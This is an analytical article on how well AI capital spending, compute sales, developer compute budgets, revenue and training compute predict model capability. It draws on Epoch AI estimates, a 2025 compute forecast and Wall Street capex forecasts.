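The slowdown hasn't started, so the predicted delays remain untested. According to Epoch AI, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI also expected its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 10 in 2027.

A rough check gives less support to the claim that capability grows in proportion to compute. OpenAI's total compute grew between 3.2-fold and 4.5-fold in 2025, depending on the method, but research and development fell from about 74% of its compute spending to half. Its research compute therefore grew about 2.2-fold to 3.1-fold. Over the whole period the model covers, research compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, close to the growth rate of the time horizon. If capability grew in strict proportion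 to research compute, progress in 2025 should have been normal or a little slow.

Epoch AI's index suggests the opposite. Since reasoning models arrived, it has risen more than twice as fast as it did for models without reasoning. This isn't a clean test, because the index covers all developers and doesn't measure time horizons. Still, the most likely explanation is that reasoning changed how much capability developers got from each unit of compute, which the model treats as fixed.

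Epoch AI expects a slowdown in compute to have milder effects than the model implies. It sees no reason to expect progress to stall around 2029, since developers would still have a growing stock of better chips. Both forecasts show slower progress if spending levels off, but they differ on how much algorithms would keep improving.

### A compute forecast from 2025

In *Compute Forecast*, published with the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He expected chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year and performance for a given chip size to grow 1.35-fold a year.

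The table compares his figures with Epoch AI's later estimates. The figure for the end of 2024 is inferred from Epoch AI's report that the stock tripled in 2025.

| | Forecast in April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | About 6.7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| Growth in 2025 | 2.1× | About 3× |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2024 | 460,000 | 386,000 |

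Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only about 10% too low, partly by luck. He started from too high a number and then expected too little growth, so the errors mostly cancelled. His unit also counts gains from faster 4-bit arithmetic. In that unit, buyers acquired 15.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, compared with the 11 million he had expected.

The forecast of 18 million would have been scored differently in January 2026. It looked slightly high then, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million.

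Dean's forecast of 40 million for the end of 2026 is probably too low as well. If compute sold grows between 1.9-fold and 2.5-fold this year, the stock will reach about 45 million to 53 million. To reach 100 million a year later, sales would have to grow between 1.4-fold and 2.2-fold in 2027, which is plausible.

Dean was right that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit chip production in 2025. But he thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely before 2028, and TSMC's 3 nm wafers ran short in 2026. Extra spending seems to have made up for the shortage. Dean expected $600 billion of AI data-centre spending worldwide in 2026. The hyperscalers alone are on course for $777 billion of capital spending that year, though that includes non-AI equipment.

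The AI Futures Project had forecast 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* says the project's forthcoming work predicts slower growth in later years, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography.

Dean's success is evidence only for the first premise, so we can learn little from it about whether spending predicts capability. He based the production forecast on factories and chip designs, and it doesn't depend on what *AI 2027* predicts about AI itself.

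### Analysts who expected spending to slow

Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that Wall Street analysts expected hyperscaler capex to grow about 20% in both 2024 and 2025, but it grew more than 50% each year.

In December 2025, the consensus forecast for capital spending in 2026 was $527 billion. Analysts expected growth to slow to 25% by the end of that year, but spending in the June quarter was 87% higher than a year earlier. Goldman Sachs noted that, based on past investment booms, the consensus could be up to $200 billion too low, which would put spending at up to $727 billion. Vanguard's figure is higher still, at $777 billion.

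Higher prices explain only part of the error. If they account for 13% of 2026 spending, as they did at Microsoft, the total without them is about $676 billion, still 28% above the consensus. Goldman Sachs has since called the consensus for 2027 "likely too conservative". Analysts also made the forecasts in which capex levels off after 2027, so those forecasts deserve some suspicion.

The consensus forecast implied that capex would grow about 27% in 2026, but 87% now looks likely. An error this large matters less for predicting capability than for predicting Nvidia's sales. Even if all the extra money bought compute at the usual rate, it would change a normal year's growth in effective compute by only about 14% on a log scale. That assumes training compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold in a normal year.

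### Spending on answers

Training compute also excludes some spending that directly raises test scores. A reasoning model can often do better by generating more text before it answers, which makes each use more expensive.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what it cost to run different models through the same tests. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, they attribute a fall of about a factor of 3 each year to better algorithms. But the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

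Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, improved about half as fast when researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Higher spending per answer contributed less to progress on a mathematics test and on software tasks. Models may have gained more there from extra training, which doesn't directly raise the cost of an answer.

This is some of the best evidence that spending increases capability, but it concerns running costs. Those costs eventually require capital spending, because a hyperscaler has to buy the chips first. Because of these costs, the best score in a given year can also overstate what most users get for their money.

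Scores can also mislead because a high-scoring model may still fall short on real work. Epoch AI's *Publications* page summarises a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for employees.

### Why capex is a poor guide to who leads

Those two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company owns many chips, so their capital spending would have predicted their success very poorly. Amazon planned the largest capital budget of any hyperscaler in 2026, and much of its AI capacity serves Anthropic. Google owns far more AI chips than Anthropic or OpenAI, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind both in coding by AI agents.

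A company's compute doesn't fully determine how capable its models are either. Anthropic had about 30% less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Skill, data and the choice of what to train for seem to matter a lot when developers have roughly similar amounts of compute. They would probably matter less if one developer had a hundred times as much as another.

### Indicators closer to capability

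Several other measures are closer than capex to the work that improves models. The growth rates below cover slightly different periods.

| Indicator | Growth a year | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | 1.7× (1.9× in 2026) | Includes buildings, ordinary servers and higher prices |
| AI compute sold | 2.5× | Includes chips that select adverts or serve customers |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | Comes from a model, and measures use more than training |
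| Developers' compute spending | OpenAI 3×, Anthropic 4× | Depends on rental prices |
| Developers' revenue | OpenAI 3.4×, Anthropic 7× to 10× | Depends on capability as well as paying for it |
| Frontier training compute | 5× | Developers of closed models disclose little |

The amount of compute sold is the best measure for the industry as a whole. It avoids most of the problems that make capex misleading, and analysts can estimate it each quarter from suppliers' accounts. But it doesn't show which developers get the chips.

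For a single developer, compute spending is a more useful predictor of capability than capital spending, and the part spent on research and training is especially useful. That part can grow much more slowly than total compute spending, as it did at OpenAI in 2025. Few developers publish the breakdown, and those that do usually publish it long after they have spent the money.

Revenue may be more useful for predicting spending than for predicting capability. Dean expected the leading developer's revenue and costs to grow together, about threefold a year, with customer demand justifying each expansion. In that account, better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute helps produce better models. Using revenue to predict capability is therefore partly circular, because revenue itself depends on capability.

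Revenue growth is also much less steady than capability growth. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* reported that after July 2025, Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed from 10-fold to 7-fold a year. Its annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of more than 80-fold a year. By the third quarter, growth had fallen to about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI's capability index rose at 14 points a year throughout.

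Frontier training compute should be the best predictor of capability because it measures what goes into the models themselves. But Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold trend may no longer hold. If developers now put more of their effort into data, experiments and longer answers, the compute used in the final training run will also predict a model's capability less well.

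Capex still has the practical advantage that companies announce it in advance. A hyperscaler's budget gives some idea of how many data centres it will open over the next year or two, before anyone can count the chips inside them.
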